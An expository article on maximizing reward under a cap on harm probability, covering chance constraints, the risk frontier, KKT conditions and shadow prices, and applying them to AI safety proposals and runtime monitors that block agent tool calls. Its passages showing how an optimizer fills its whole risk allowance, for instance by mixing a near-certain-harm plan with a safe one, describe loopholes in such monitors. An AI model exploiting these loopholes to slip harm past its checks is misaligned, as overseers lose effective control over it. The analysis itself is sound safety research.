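# Shadow prices of caps on the probability of harm

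## Maximizing reward under a cap on harm probability

Constrained optimization is the mathematics of maximizing one quantity while keeping another within a limit. When the limit is on the probability of harm, the task is to find the plan with the highest reward among those whose probability of harm is small enough. Economists call the extra reward from slightly loosening the limit, per unit of loosening, its shadow price. The idea has become relevant to artificial intelligence because several proposals for making AI systems safe cap the probability of harm and leave the system free to pursue its task within that cap.

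A *plan* is a complete rule for acting, one that fixes what the system does in every situation it may meet. The world is partly random, so a single plan can lead to many outcomes. The plan's *expected reward*, J, is the average reward over those outcomes, each weighted by its probability. The designer also marks out a *harm event*, the set of outcomes that count as harm, such as a patient's death or the leak of a confidential file. The *harm probability*, P, is the probability, computed in a stated model of the world, that the plan leads to the harm event. The *cap*, δ, is the highest harm probability a plan may have. With π standing for a plan, the problem is:

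maximize J(π) over all plans π, subject to P(π) ≤ δ.

J doesn't account for harm unless the designer also writes it into the reward, so under a 1% cap, a plan with a 0.1% probability of harm has no advantage over one with a 0.9% probability. P is also a probability inside a model, so a plan's actual probability of harm can exceed the cap even when P does not.

### Where chance constraints come from

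A *chance constraint* limits the probability of an event. Charnes, Cooper and Symonds (1958) used the first ones in *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* to schedule heating oil production for Standard Oil of New Jersey, where demand depended on the weather. Charnes, Cooper and colleagues (1972) later recalled in *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming* that the first attempt had modelled the weather as an opponent in a game. This was a poor model because the weather does not anticipate a company's decisions or try to harm it. Company policy was to meet all demand, but the company had been unable to do so on several past occasions. The modellers therefore required the policy to hold with at least a prescribed, high probability. Charnes and Cooper (1959) presented this approach in *Chance-Constrained Programming* as a general method for planning over time under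 uncertainty.

Harm can simply be subtracted from reward when both are measured in the same unit, usually money. Andrieu, Cohen and Vázquez-Abad (2007), in *Stochastic Programming with Probability Constraints*, give the example of a pressure above which someone will almost surely die. Staying alive is hard to add up with savings in running costs, so they put it in a constraint. Forbidding the dangerous pressure outright can make the operation ruinously expensive or impossible, so some risk has to remain. Limiting the *average* pressure is mathematically convenient, but does little to show how often the pressure exceeds the fatal level. Limiting the probability of exceeding it sets the accepted risk directly.

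The choice between capping the probability of harm and using a measure that averages over the worst cases depends on the kind of failure. When a power company falls short of demand, the size and length of the shortfall matter, so the average suits the problem better. A cap on harm probability suits problems where crossing a line is already fatal, because the distance beyond the line is then irrelevant. Its weakness is that it counts all outcomes inside the harm event the same. A designer who cares about the difference between one death and a thousand needs separate events with separate caps, or another measure of risk.

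A small device connects probabilities to the rest of optimization theory. Let the indicator 1_H equal 1 if harm occurs and 0 if it does not. Its average is 1 × P + 0 × (1 − P), which is P, so

P(π) = E[1_H], when the system follows plan π.

Harm probability is thus an expectation, like J, so one can estimate it by simulation. If 40 of 10,000 simulated runs end in harm, the estimate is 0.4%. When a system chooses between plans at random, its harm probability is the average of the plans' harm probabilities, weighted by the chance of choosing each plan. This makes the graph of the example below easy to draw.

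However, the indicator jumps from 0 to 1, so a slight change of plan usually doesn't change its value in a single simulated run, and methods that improve a plan by small steps get no direction from it. Andrieu and colleagues also point out that the set of permitted plans may not be convex, so a compromise between two permitted plans may break the cap. The set may even consist of disconnected pieces.

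The problem in much of this literature is to minimize cost subject to a required reliability. In our terms, reward is minus cost, and a required reliability of 99% is a cap of 1% on the probability of failure.

### Caps in AI safety proposals

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, a position paper by Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), is the clearest source of such caps in AI safety. It describes a family of designs with three components. A *world model* describes mathematically how the AI system's outputs affect the world. A *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable, in terms of that model. A *verifier* checks the system against the specification and returns a quantitative guarantee, which is at best a proof that harm is impossible in the model and otherwise an upper bound on its probability. A bound is *sound* if the true probability of harm, relative to the world model,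 can never exceed it.

In the paper's formal definition, the specification assigns a number between 0 and 1 to each pair of plan and world model. The verifier computes or estimates that number, and the system qualifies if the result lies in a permissible set. If the number is the harm probability and the permissible set runs from 0 to δ, this requirement is the constraint P ≤ δ.

One reason for this approach is that a clean test result is only weak evidence that no failures remain, especially when users or attackers will later try inputs that the testers did not. Dalrymple and colleagues want AI systems in critical roles to meet the same standard as aircraft and nuclear plants, for which a regulator can set a tolerable frequency of accidents and demand evidence that it is met. They also argue that a system should be able to satisfy its specification completely, which removes the pressure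 to keep optimizing against it. A reward can always be higher, so an optimizer never has a reason to stop increasing it.

The reliability of a bound depends on the world model. The same paper shows that if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each of n steps, a plan proved safe in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.1% and 100 steps, the real probability of harm could be as high as about 9.5%, even though the proved probability is zero. A 1% cap on the modelled probability would then not guarantee that the real probability stays below 1%. The paper proposes including uncertainty about the model in the model itself, so that greater uncertainty gives a weaker guarantee.

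The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) built a funding programme on these ideas. Dalrymple (2024) proposed a "gatekeeper" in the programme's founding thesis, *Safeguarded AI*. This AI-based safeguard would have to prove that an autonomous system meets its specification, for example an upper bound on the probability of seriously unsafe consequences. In the thesis's second version, also titled *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), Ammann considers timely international agreement on gatekeepers less likely and shifts the programme's effort to verification tools and the resilience of society. A specification can still be a probability bound, but the bound is now measured relative to what would happen if the system did nothing. Ammann also treats the acceptable level of risk, δ in the notation above, as a choice for the people it affects, and the programme funds research on how they might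 make it.

Researchers broadly accept risk thresholds, though less often as caps on the probability of harm. *The Singapore Consensus* (Song, Xue and colleagues, 2025), a list of research priorities drawn up with more than 100 conference participants, describes thresholds that trigger action when a risk assessment crosses them. Developers often define such thresholds by what a model can do in tests. The kind of probabilistic risk assessment that nuclear and aerospace engineers use is not yet common for AI.

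Work on AI agents, which are language models that can call tools, read files and send messages, has moved closer to capping the probability of harm explicitly. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) argues that because these agents behave randomly, their safety rules should be probabilistic, for example by requiring that the chance of reading data without prior authentication be less than 0.01. In *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents*, Solko-Breslin, Mudrakarta and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) built a monitor that computes, before each tool call, an upper bound on the probability that the run has entered an unsafe state. It blocks the call if the bound exceeds a global threshold.

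An example from Solko-Breslin and colleagues shows why the threshold should apply to the whole run. An agent is about to send an outside service a text that draws on two user messages. A classifier puts the probability that the messages are sensitive at 0.45 and 0.25. A monitor that applies a threshold of 0.5 to each message lets both through. But if the two classifications are independent, the probability that at least one message is sensitive is 1 − 0.55 × 0.75, or about 0.59, and without independence it can be as high as 0.70. Solko-Breslin and colleagues assume independence only when the designer has grounds for it. Their fast method can overestimate the probability of harm but never underestimate it. A run that passes the test is therefore below the threshold in the model, but the monitor sometimes blocks an action that the cap would have allowed.

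*DreamGuard* (2026) describes a learned world model that scores each proposed action for immediate danger and accumulated risk, then passes, holds or blocks it. In *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026) give a whole workflow one shared budget and deduct each step's safety cost, so a risky early step leaves less for later ones. They limit a weighted average of the worst outcomes instead of a probability, arguing that a plain average can hide a rare but severe failure.

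*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes a guardrail that withholds an answer when releasing it would raise the log-odds of a designated harm by at least a set threshold. The odds of an event are P/(1 − P), and a fixed rise in their logarithm multiplies them by a fixed factor. Doubling the odds raises a harm probability of 1% to just under 2%, but raises a probability of one in a million only to about two in a million. The rule can therefore be converted to a cap on P only when the background risk is known. The paper separates the threshold for a single answer from the one for the whole deployment, because many acceptable answers could add up to an unacceptable total. It suggests dividing the system's allowance among its releases, but does not specify how individual increases add up.

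The agent behind each of these monitors maximizes reward, to whatever extent training has made it good at its task, while the monitor itself does not. "Maximize J subject to P ≤ δ" idealizes this arrangement by assuming that the agent optimizes perfectly and that the monitor computes the probability of harm exactly. Real agents and monitors don't meet these assumptions, but the consequences of a cap are easiest to see in the ideal case.

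### The risk frontier

How much reward does a given cap allow? The *risk frontier* V(δ) is the highest expected reward attainable with harm probability at most δ:

V(δ) = max { J(π) : P(π) ≤ δ }.

(If no single plan attains the maximum, V(δ) is the least upper bound of the rewards; if no plan meets the cap, it is undefined.)

The frontier V(δ) never falls as δ rises. If δ₁ < δ₂, any plan with P ≤ δ₁ also has P ≤ δ₂, so the best plan under δ₁ is still available under δ₂, and V(δ₂) ≥ V(δ₁). The proof does not assume smoothness, convexity or anything about what the plans do. Whether V rises or stays flat depends on whether riskier plans bring more reward.

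### An example with three plans

Suppose a system has three plans to choose from.

| Plan | Expected reward J | Harm probability P |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0% |
| B | 16 | 1% |
| C | 20 | 4% |

If the system must pick one plan outright, the frontier is a step function. The maximum reward stays at 10 until the cap reaches 1%, then jumps to 16, and then to 20 when the cap reaches 4%.

The steps disappear if the system may use a *mixed policy*, which picks one of the plans at random before acting and then follows it. Charnes and colleagues allowed for such randomized rules in 1972 by treating the draw as another random variable. J and P are both expectations, so a mixed policy's reward and harm probability are averages of the plans' values, weighted by the chance of drawing each plan. An even chance of A or B gives a reward of 13 and a harm probability of 0.5%.

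| Cap δ | Best single plan | Its reward | Best mixed policy | V(δ) with mixing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | A | 10 | A | 10 |
| 0.5% | A | 10 | A or B, even chances | 13 |
| 1% | B | 16 | B | 16 |
| 2% | B | 16 | B with chance 2/3, C with chance 1/3 | 17.33 |
| 4% | C | 20 | C | 20 |
| 6% | C | 20 | C | 20 |

When reward is plotted against the cap δ, the frontier with mixing rises in a straight line from 10 at δ = 0 to 16 at δ = 1%, then in a less steep line to 20 at δ = 4%, and is flat from there on. At a cap of 6%, the best policy has only a 4% probability of harm, so the cap is *slack*. At 2%, the best mixed policy uses the whole allowance, so the cap is *binding*.

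Mixing plans assumes that the cap applies to the probability of harm before the random draw. Under the 0.5% cap, the system follows plan B half of the time, and plan B alone has twice the permitted harm probability. If a designer wants every plan the system follows to meet the cap, the maximum reward rises in steps as the cap is loosened.

The standard tool for such problems is the *Lagrangian*, J(π) − λ(P(π) − δ), in which the *multiplier* λ is at least zero. It replaces the hard limit with a penalty, subtracting λ from the plan's reward for each unit of harm probability above the cap and adding λ for each unit below it. (A designer can also set a penalty directly, in place of a cap, but here λ has to be worked out from the problem.) For a plan that meets the cap, P − δ is zero or negative, so the Lagrangian is at least as large as J. Its maximum over all plans, permitted or not, is therefore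 at least V(δ) for any λ. The best multiplier makes this upper bound as low as possible, and Andrieu and colleagues note that an optimal multiplier measures how sensitive the best attainable value is to the level of the constraint. In the example, suppose the cap is 1% and λ is 2 units of reward per percentage point. Plan A then scores 10 + 2 = 12, plan B scores 16, and plan C scores 20 − 6 = 14. A mixed policy scores an average of these and cannot exceed the highest, so no policy that meets the cap has a reward above 16, the reward of plan B.

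## Why the best permitted plan uses the whole allowance

A cap on the probability of harm sets only a maximum, but in the three-plan example the best mixed policy used the whole allowance at 0.5%, 1%, 2% and 4%, and left some unused only at 6%. It used the allowance because riskier plans bring more reward, not because the problem rewards harm itself. The frontier argument below proves this with almost no assumptions about the plans. The mixing argument and the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions require stronger assumptions but give stronger conclusions.

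### The frontier argument

Let π* be an optimal plan under the cap δ, so that J(π*) = V(δ), and suppose that its harm probability p is below δ. Then π* also meets the stricter cap p. The best reward under that stricter cap is therefore at least J(π*), which means V(p) ≥ V(δ). But the frontier never falls as the cap rises, so V(p) ≤ V(δ) as well. Hence

V(p) = V(δ).

If an optimal plan has a harm probability p below the cap δ, tightening the cap to p would not lower the best achievable reward, V. So if V is strictly lower at every cap below δ, every optimal plan has a harm probability of exactly δ.

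The proof assumes only that an optimal plan exists. There may be three plans or infinitely many, the set of permitted plans may consist of separate pieces, and the system may or may not randomize. If the system must pick A, B or C outright, every cap below 1% allows less reward than a 1% cap, so the optimal plan under a 1% cap uses the whole allowance. At a 2% cap, V is still 16, and plan B leaves half of the allowance unused.

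The argument's weakness is that its premise concerns V, which a designer seldom knows in advance. A flat stretch of the frontier also doesn't determine which plan the system will follow. Suppose another plan, D, has a reward of 16 and a harm probability of 2%. Under a 2% cap, B and D tie, and the objective gives no reason to prefer B, the safer plan. Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) discuss this problem in *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, for controllers that must stay safe over a whole run. A small penalty λ per unit of harm probability breaks the tie, and they show that any reward lost is at most λ times the reduction in harm probability. With a penalty of 0.1 per percentage point, B scores 15.9 and D scores 15.8.

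### The mixing argument

If the system may choose between plans at random, the proof no longer needs a premise about V. Suppose that π* is an optimal mixed policy under the cap δ, that its harm probability p is below δ, and that some plan ρ has a higher reward. Let r be the harm probability of ρ. It must be above δ, since otherwise ρ would be permitted and π* would not be optimal. Now let the system follow ρ with a small probability ε and π* the rest of the time. Reward and harm probability are both averages, so the new policy has

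reward J(π*) + ε[J(ρ) − J(π*)] and harm probability p + ε(r − p).

The reward is higher than J(π*) for any ε above zero. The harm probability stays within the cap as long as

ε ≤ (δ − p)/(r − p),

and the right-hand side is positive because p < δ < r. A permitted policy therefore beats π*, which contradicts the assumption that π* was optimal. So no plan has a higher reward than π*, whatever its risk. *When the system may mix plans, a slack cap means that the chosen policy would be the best one even with no cap.*

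Under the 2% cap, for instance, plan B leaves one percentage point unused, and plan C has a higher reward. The formula gives ε = (2 − 1)/(4 − 1) = 1/3, and following C a third of the time raises the reward from 16 to 17.33.

The cap doesn't limit how dangerous the plan ρ can be, because it applies only to the average probability of harm. For example, if we add a plan E that brings a reward of 1,000 and is certain to cause harm, the best policy under the 2% cap is to follow A with probability 98% and E with probability 2%, for an expected reward of 29.8.

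Statisticians use the same step in the Neyman–Pearson approach to hypothesis testing, where a test chooses between two explanations of some data. The test should detect the second explanation as often as possible, but its probability of wrongly rejecting the first must not exceed a cap. To rule out tests that leave some of the cap unused, *Hypothesis Testing* (2001), Richard Lockhart's lecture notes at Simon Fraser University, mixes them with the rule "always reject". That rule always detects the second explanation when it is true and always wrongly rejects the first when that is true, so r = 1 and the rule's weight in the mixture is (δ − p)/(1 − p).

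In one example in the notes, a coin that is either fair or lands heads three-quarters of the time is tossed five times. A test that rejects fairness only after five heads wrongly rejects a fair coin with probability 1/32, or about 3.1%. Rejecting after four heads as well would raise this to 18.75%. Under a 5% cap, the best test always rejects after five heads and rejects with probability 0.12 after exactly four. It uses the full 5% and detects the biased coin about 28.5% of the time, compared with 23.7% for the test that rejects only after five heads. Lockhart adds that nobody randomizes like this in practice. Statisticians instead set the cap at a level that a test without a random draw can meet exactly.

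An optimal mixture never needs more than two plans. Schmid and colleagues plot every plan as a point, with cost on one axis and safety on the other. Mixing plans fills in the region between these points. The best policies lie on the edge of that region, and any point on the edge is a mixture of at most two plans. Choosing actions at random during the run achieves nothing more than choosing one plan at random at the start.

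Problems of this type, which maximize average reward under a hard limit on the average of a second quantity, go back at least to Beutler and Ross's *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* (1985). A recent example is *Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation of Multiple Markov Sources Under Constraints* (2024), in which the cap limits how often a sensor transmits. If the best uncapped policy already transmits rarely enough, it is optimal and may leave part of the allowance unused. Otherwise, the optimum uses the whole allowance. It is either a single policy that transmits exactly as often as the cap allows, or a mixture of one policy that breaks the cap and one that keeps it, weighted so that the average transmission rate equals the cap.

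### Counting harm before the draw

The mixing argument holds only if the cap applies before the random draw. A verifier that checks each plan against the 2% cap after the draw blocks C. If the system must then use B, it leaves half of its allowance unused, even though a riskier plan would bring more reward.

Chance events in the world can have the same effect as a random draw by the system. *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Ho, Becker and colleagues, 2023) describes a rover that must take one of two tunnels. Tunnel A brings more reward but has a 50% chance of containing rocks, which damage the wheels. Tunnel B has no rocks. The limit on expected damage amounts to a 50% cap on the probability of damage. Before the rover chooses, a sensor that is right 80% of the time reports on tunnel A. The probability of damage in tunnel A is 80% after a report of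 rocks and 20% after a report of no rocks. The two reports are equally likely, so a plan to take tunnel A whatever the sensor reports has a 50% probability of damage and meets the cap.

That plan is also optimal. In half of all runs, the rover therefore drives into a tunnel where damage is 80% likely, even though the safe tunnel is open. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour "stochastic self-destruction". Forbidding the system to randomize does not prevent it, because the plan contains no random choice.

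Their remedy is to impose the limit again at every later point in the run, counting the expected cost incurred so far. They prove that some optimal plan then involves no randomization. Each option in a random choice must now meet the limit by itself, so the system can no longer offset a dangerous option with a safe one, and the mixing argument fails. The frontier argument still works if p is the highest risk the plan reaches at any point in the run.

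### The Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions

Many plans consist of settings that can vary continuously, such as a speed or a dose. Let x be the list of settings, and suppose that J and P change smoothly with x. The *gradient* of J, written ∇J, lists how fast J changes with each setting, and it points in the direction in which J rises fastest. At the best permitted settings, P ≤ δ and there is a multiplier λ with

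∇J = λ∇P,
λ ≥ 0,
λ(P − δ) = 0.

Together with the cap, these are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions. Lee (2026), in *Optimization, Optimal Control, and Reinforcement Learning for Robotics*, gives them for minimizing a cost, and replacing negative cost with reward gives the form above.

The equation ∇J = λ∇P is called *stationarity*. When λ is positive, reward and harm probability rise fastest in the same direction. If the two gradients pointed in different directions, some small change to the settings would raise the reward while lowering the harm probability, so x would not be the best choice.

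The condition λ ≥ 0 rules out the case where reward and harm increase in exactly opposite directions. In that case λ would be negative, and the system could gain reward by becoming safer.

The last equation, *complementary slackness*, requires the product of the multiplier λ and the unused allowance δ − P to be zero. When P is below δ, the cap permits any small change to the plan, so the reward must be at a peak. Both ∇J and λ are then zero. When λ is above zero, P must equal δ, which means the cap binds.

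The best permitted plan can use the whole allowance even when the cap's shadow price, λ, is zero. Suppose a delivery robot travelling at speed x has a collision probability of x percent and earns a reward of 8x − x². The reward peaks at speed 4, beyond which the extra wear on the robot outweighs the time saved. Under a 2% cap, the robot drives at speed 2, where its reward would still rise with speed, so λ is positive (4 units of reward per percentage point). Under a 6% cap, it drives at speed 4 and leaves part of the allowance unused, so λ is zero. Under a 4% cap, it also drives at speed 4 and uses the whole allowance, but λ is still zero because the reward has reached its peak.

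The best settings satisfy the KKT conditions if J and P are smooth and, when the cap binds, ∇P is not zero there. But settings that satisfy the conditions are not necessarily the best. Lee's result covers convex problems, in which J curves downward and P curves upward, and harm probabilities often lack this shape. The conditions may then hold at a local peak, where every small change lowers the reward but a very different and riskier plan may bring much more. The cap can be slack at such a peak, with λ at zero. The mixing argument excludes this case because it compares the chosen policy with every other plan, however different.

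Complementary slackness itself does not depend on gradients. For any λ ≥ 0, the maximum of the Lagrangian J − λ(P − δ) over all plans is at least V(δ). Suppose that for some λ the two are equal, which means that there is no duality gap. Then every optimal plan π* satisfies

V(δ) ≥ J(π*) − λ[P(π*) − δ] ≥ J(π*) = V(δ).

The first inequality holds because V(δ) is the maximum of the Lagrangian, and the second because π* meets the cap and λ is not negative. The two ends are equal, so the middle term equals them too, which means λ[P(π*) − δ] = 0.

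Schmid and colleagues prove that mixed policies close the duality gap in their control problem if a finite multiplier is enough to enforce the required safety. *Linear Quadratic Control with Risk Constraints* (2021) proves complementary slackness for a controller with a limit on a risk measure, which means that either the multiplier is zero or the risk equals the limit. In *Risk Allocation for Multi-agent Systems using Tâtonnement* (2009), Ono and Williams apply the KKT conditions to several vehicles that share one cap on the probability of mission failure. They interpret the multiplier as a price for risk, and if it is positive, the vehicles together take all the risk the cap allows.

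### The three plans at four caps

The example can now be checked against these results. With mixing allowed, the best policies are:

| Cap δ | Best mixed policy | Harm probability used | V just below the cap | V just above the cap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | A 1/2, B 1/2 | 0.5% | rising | rising |
| 2% | B 2/3, C 1/3 | 2% | rising | rising |
| 4% | C | 4% | rising | flat |
| 6% | C | 4% | flat | flat |

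With the cap at 0.5%, choosing C with probability 1/8 and A otherwise would also use the whole allowance, but the reward would be only 11.25 instead of 13. An optimal policy here must therefore use the whole allowance and use it on the right plans.

At 2%, likewise, an even mixture of A and C would use the full 2%, but its reward is 15 instead of 17.33.

The 4% cap is the only one that binds even though loosening it would not raise the reward. Whether a cap binds depends on the frontier's slope just to its left. The frontier rises up to 4%, so any tighter cap would mean less reward, and by the frontier argument every optimal policy uses the full 4%. The value of loosening the cap depends on the slope just to its right, where the frontier is flat. A regulator who finds a system exactly at its cap therefore can't conclude that a looser cap would raise its reward.

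Any multiplier from zero up to the slope on the left satisfies the optimality conditions at this corner. When λ is zero, the objective is just J, which C maximizes. As λ rises, C still scores higher than B until the penalty on its three extra percentage points of harm equals its four extra units of reward, at λ = 4/3 units per percentage point.

### When a cap is rightly slack

The simplest case of a slack cap is a task whose best plan is already safe enough. Schmid and colleagues call such a problem trivial and recommend checking for it first. The check is to solve the problem without the cap, find the safest of the plans tied for the highest reward, and compare its harm probability with δ. In the three-plan example, that plan is C, which has a harm probability of 4%, so every cap above 4% is slack.

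Harm may also reduce the reward. Suppose that each collision of the delivery robot destroys goods worth 200 units. At speed x the expected loss is 200 × x/100, or 2x, and the reward becomes 6x − x², which peaks at speed 3. The probability of a collision at that speed is 3%, so under a 4% cap the robot leaves a quarter of its allowance unused. A collision penalty that the designer wrote into the objective could have the same effect.

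Extra risk sometimes brings no benefit. Ono and Williams simulated two unmanned aircraft fighting a forest fire, with a cap of 0.1% on the probability of losing either one. Flying low over the fire is more effective but riskier. The aircraft used the full 0.1%, but the water tanker took 99.9% of its share of the risk directly above the fire. Away from the fire, both aircraft flew as high as they could because flying low had no benefit. On a mission with no reason to fly low anywhere, they would have little use for the allowance. Ono and Williams describe the general case in economic terms, saying that the price of risk is zero if supply exceeds demand at every price.

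Another limit may constrain the system before the cap on harm does. If the delivery robot's motor can't exceed speed 1.5, a 2% cap may be slack even though the reward is still rising with speed. The mixing argument then applies only to plans that the motor can carry out. In the KKT conditions each limit has its own multiplier, and when the cap is slack, the motor limit's multiplier is positive and the harm cap's is zero. Loosening the cap would not increase the reward unless the robot also had a stronger motor.

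In these cases, unused allowance does not indicate poor optimization, nor does it when plans are indivisible and the system may not mix them. However, a verifier that overestimates the probability of harm can make a cap look slack when it is not. The monitor that Solko-Breslin and colleagues built for AI agents compares its threshold with an upper bound on the harm probability. If that bound were always twice the modelled probability, an agent under a 2% threshold would have to stop at a modelled probability of 1%, because the bound would already have reached 2%. A more accurate bound would let the agent take more risk in pursuit of reward under the same threshold.

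## What the multiplier measures

Complementary slackness uses only the sign of the multiplier λ. The size of λ is a price. Where the risk frontier V(δ) is smooth and there is no duality gap, λ equals the frontier's slope,

V′(δ) = λ,

which is the extra reward per unit of extra permitted harm probability, for a slight loosening of the cap.

Gao (2019), in *Characterizing Shadow Price via Lagrangian Multiplier for Nonsmooth Problem*, credits the economist Jan Tinbergen with proposing shadow prices in the 1930s and Leonid Kantorovich with showing that they equal Lagrange multipliers. The lecture notes *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* illustrate the idea with a firm that makes goods from limited raw materials. The shadow price of a material is the profit that one more unit would bring, which is what the firm would pay for that unit. Under a cap on the probability of harm, the permitted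 probability plays the role of the limited material.

### Deriving the price

Suppose that a plan consists of settings x that can vary continuously, that the cap binds, and that the best settings x*(δ) move smoothly as the cap changes. Lee derives the price for a problem that minimizes cost. For reward, the steps are:

1. The frontier is the reward of the best settings, V(δ) = J(x*(δ)). By the chain rule, V′(δ) = ∇J · dx*/dδ. (The dot means: multiply each setting's effect on reward by the speed at which that setting moves, then add the products.)
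2. At the best settings, stationarity gives ∇J = λ∇P. Hence V′(δ) = λ(∇P · dx*/dδ).
3. The cap binds at every nearby δ, so P(x*(δ)) = δ. Differentiating both sides gives ∇P · dx*/dδ = 1.
4. Therefore V′(δ) = λ.

The rate at which the settings change, dx*/dδ, has dropped out, so we can find the value of loosening the cap without knowing how the plan would change. This is a case of the *envelope theorem*, which describes how the best attainable value responds when a parameter of the problem changes.

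The proof in *Shadow Prices and Lagrangian Duality* differentiates the whole Lagrangian instead, and it covers slack caps too. At the optimum, J − λ(P − δ) equals V(δ), because complementary slackness makes the second term zero. Its derivative with respect to δ is

(∇J − λ∇P) · dx*/dδ − (P − δ) dλ/dδ + λ.

The first two terms are zero, which leaves only λ. Stationarity makes the first term zero. The second is zero because either the cap binds and P − δ is zero, or the cap is slack and λ stays at zero when δ changes slightly.

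At speed x, the delivery robot earns a reward of 8x − x² and has an x percent probability of collision. Under a 2% cap, it earns 12 at speed 2, and the shadow price is 4 units of reward per percentage point. At that price, raising the cap to 2.1% should raise the reward to 12.40, and the robot actually earns 12.39 by driving at speed 2.1. The prediction holds only if the robot adjusts its plan, because it would still earn 12 if it kept driving at speed 2.

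λ is measured in reward per unit of probability, where one unit is the whole range from impossible to certain. The robot's shadow price of 4 per percentage point is therefore a λ of 400, or 0.0004 for a change of one in a million. Lee makes the same point with a power limit, whose shadow price is in dollars per kilowatt. If the designer measures reward in pence instead of pounds, λ becomes a hundred times larger even though the system is the same, so the shadow prices of two systems are comparable only if their rewards use the same unit.

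### A bound for changes of any size

The derivative covers small changes to the cap. Another result covers changes of any size and requires no smoothness. It assumes only that there is no duality gap at the cap δ, so no plan's Lagrangian exceeds V(δ). Every plan π, permitted or not, then satisfies

J(π) ≤ V(δ) + λ(P(π) − δ).

Now change the cap to δ′. Any plan that meets the new cap has P(π) ≤ δ′, and λ is not negative, so the plan's reward is at most V(δ) + λ(δ′ − δ). This includes the best such plan, so

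V(δ′) ≤ V(δ) + λ(δ′ − δ).

On a graph, the right-hand side is a line with slope λ that touches the frontier at δ and never falls below it.

The bound is lopsided, as Boyd and Vandenberghe point out in *Convex Optimization* for the equivalent minimization problem. Loosening the cap gains at most λ times the change, so a low λ means that loosening brings little reward. Tightening it loses at least λ times the change, so a high λ means that tightening loses a lot. But a high λ does not guarantee that a much looser cap would bring a lot of reward, and a low λ does not guarantee that a much tighter cap would lose only a little. For the robot under its 2% cap, the bound allows a reward of up to 28 at a 6% cap, but the actual reward is 16. At a cap of zero, the bound allows up to 4, but the robot earns nothing because it cannot move.

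Boyd and Vandenberghe also use the bound to prove V′(δ) = λ again, without assuming anything about how the plan changes. The average slope of the frontier is at most λ from δ to any looser cap, and at least λ from any tighter cap to δ. So if the frontier has a single slope at δ, that slope is λ.

The same bound explains why the price falls, or at least never rises, as the cap loosens. Take two caps δ₁ < δ₂ with multipliers λ₁ and λ₂, and no duality gap at either. Applying the bound once from each cap gives

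λ₂(δ₂ − δ₁) ≤ V(δ₂) − V(δ₁) ≤ λ₁(δ₂ − δ₁),

so λ₂ ≤ λ₁. A frontier of this kind is *concave*: each further unit of allowance adds no more reward than the one before. An optimizer with a small allowance uses it on the risks that bring the most reward per unit of harm probability, and only a larger allowance makes room for worse bargains.

The frontier is concave if the system can mix policies by choosing between them at random. If it chooses with equal probability between the best policies for caps δ₁ and δ₂, it earns the average of V(δ₁) and V(δ₂), and its probability of harm is at most the average of the two caps. The value of the frontier at the average cap is therefore at least the average of V(δ₁) and V(δ₂). Without mixing, parts of the frontier can be convex, as in a portfolio problem that Andrieu and colleagues describe, and the price can then rise as the cap loosens.

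### Prices in the three-plan example

In the three-plan example, moving from plan A to plan B adds 6 units of reward and 0.01 of harm probability, so the price is 6/0.01 = 600. Moving from B to C adds 4 units of reward and 0.03 of harm probability, for a price of 133.3. With mixing allowed, the prices are:

| Cap δ | V(δ) | λ per unit of probability | λ per percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| between 0% and 1% | rises from 10 to 16 | 600 | 6 |
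| exactly 1% | 16 | anything from 133.3 to 600 | 1.33 to 6 |
| between 1% and 4% | rises from 16 to 20 | 133.3 | 1.33 |
| exactly 4% | 20 | anything from 0 to 133.3 | 0 to 1.33 |
| above 4% | 20 | 0 | 0 |

The price stays constant between the corners because the system only shifts weight between the same two plans. Choosing those weights is a *linear program*, a problem in which the objective and the limits are weighted sums of the quantities to be chosen. *Optimal robust comonotonic risk sharing under operational constraints* (2026) states the general result that, for such problems, the graph of the optimal value consists of straight pieces and every optimal multiplier is the slope of a line that touches the graph without crossing it.

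At a corner, or *kink*, many lines do this. The proof in the first section that no policy can beat plan B under a 1% cap used a multiplier of 2 per percentage point, or 200 per unit, but any value from 133.3 to 600 would have worked. The highest score is 16 at both ends of that range. With λ at 600, plans A and B both score 16 and C scores 2. With λ at 133.3, B and C both score 16 and A scores 11.33.

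An algorithm that solves the problem at the 1% cap may return any of these multipliers, and the one it returns can greatly overstate the value of loosening the cap. With a multiplier of 600, one would predict that a 2% cap adds 6 units of reward, but it adds only 1.33. Gao proves that every multiplier is an upper bound on the rate of gain from loosening a limit, and recommends using the smallest. His example minimizes a cost that equals 2x when x is positive and x when x is negative, with x required to be at least zero. The best choice is x = 0, and every multiplier from 1 to 2 satisfies the optimality conditions. Letting x fall slightly below zero lowers the cost by 1 per unit of x, and forcing x above zero raises the cost by 2 per unit. The smallest multiplier is therefore the rate of gain from loosening the limit, and the largest is the rate of loss from tightening it.

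Kinks also appear when two limits stop the system at the same point. Suppose the delivery robot has a 2% cap and a motor that cannot exceed speed 2. At that speed, its reward still rises by 4 per unit of speed. The optimality conditions require the multipliers on the cap and the motor to add up to 4 but don't determine the split, so the multiplier on the cap can be anything from 0 to 4 per percentage point. Loosening the cap alone doesn't raise the reward, because the motor still limits the robot to speed 2, but tightening it lowers the reward by 4 per percentage point. Lee gives a similar example with infinitely many valid pairs of multipliers.

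### A worked example with normal noise

Andrieu and colleagues solve a small problem in which the harm probability comes from a normal distribution. The task is to choose a number u that minimizes the cost ½(u − 1)², subject to

P(u ≤ ξ) ≥ 0.7,

where ξ is a normal random variable with mean −2 and standard deviation 0.1. One can think of u as the load on a cable and of ξ as the cable's uncertain strength, on a scale that happens to include negative numbers. Harm occurs when the load exceeds the strength. The reward is minus the cost, the harm probability is F(u), the probability that ξ lies below u, and the cap is 30%.

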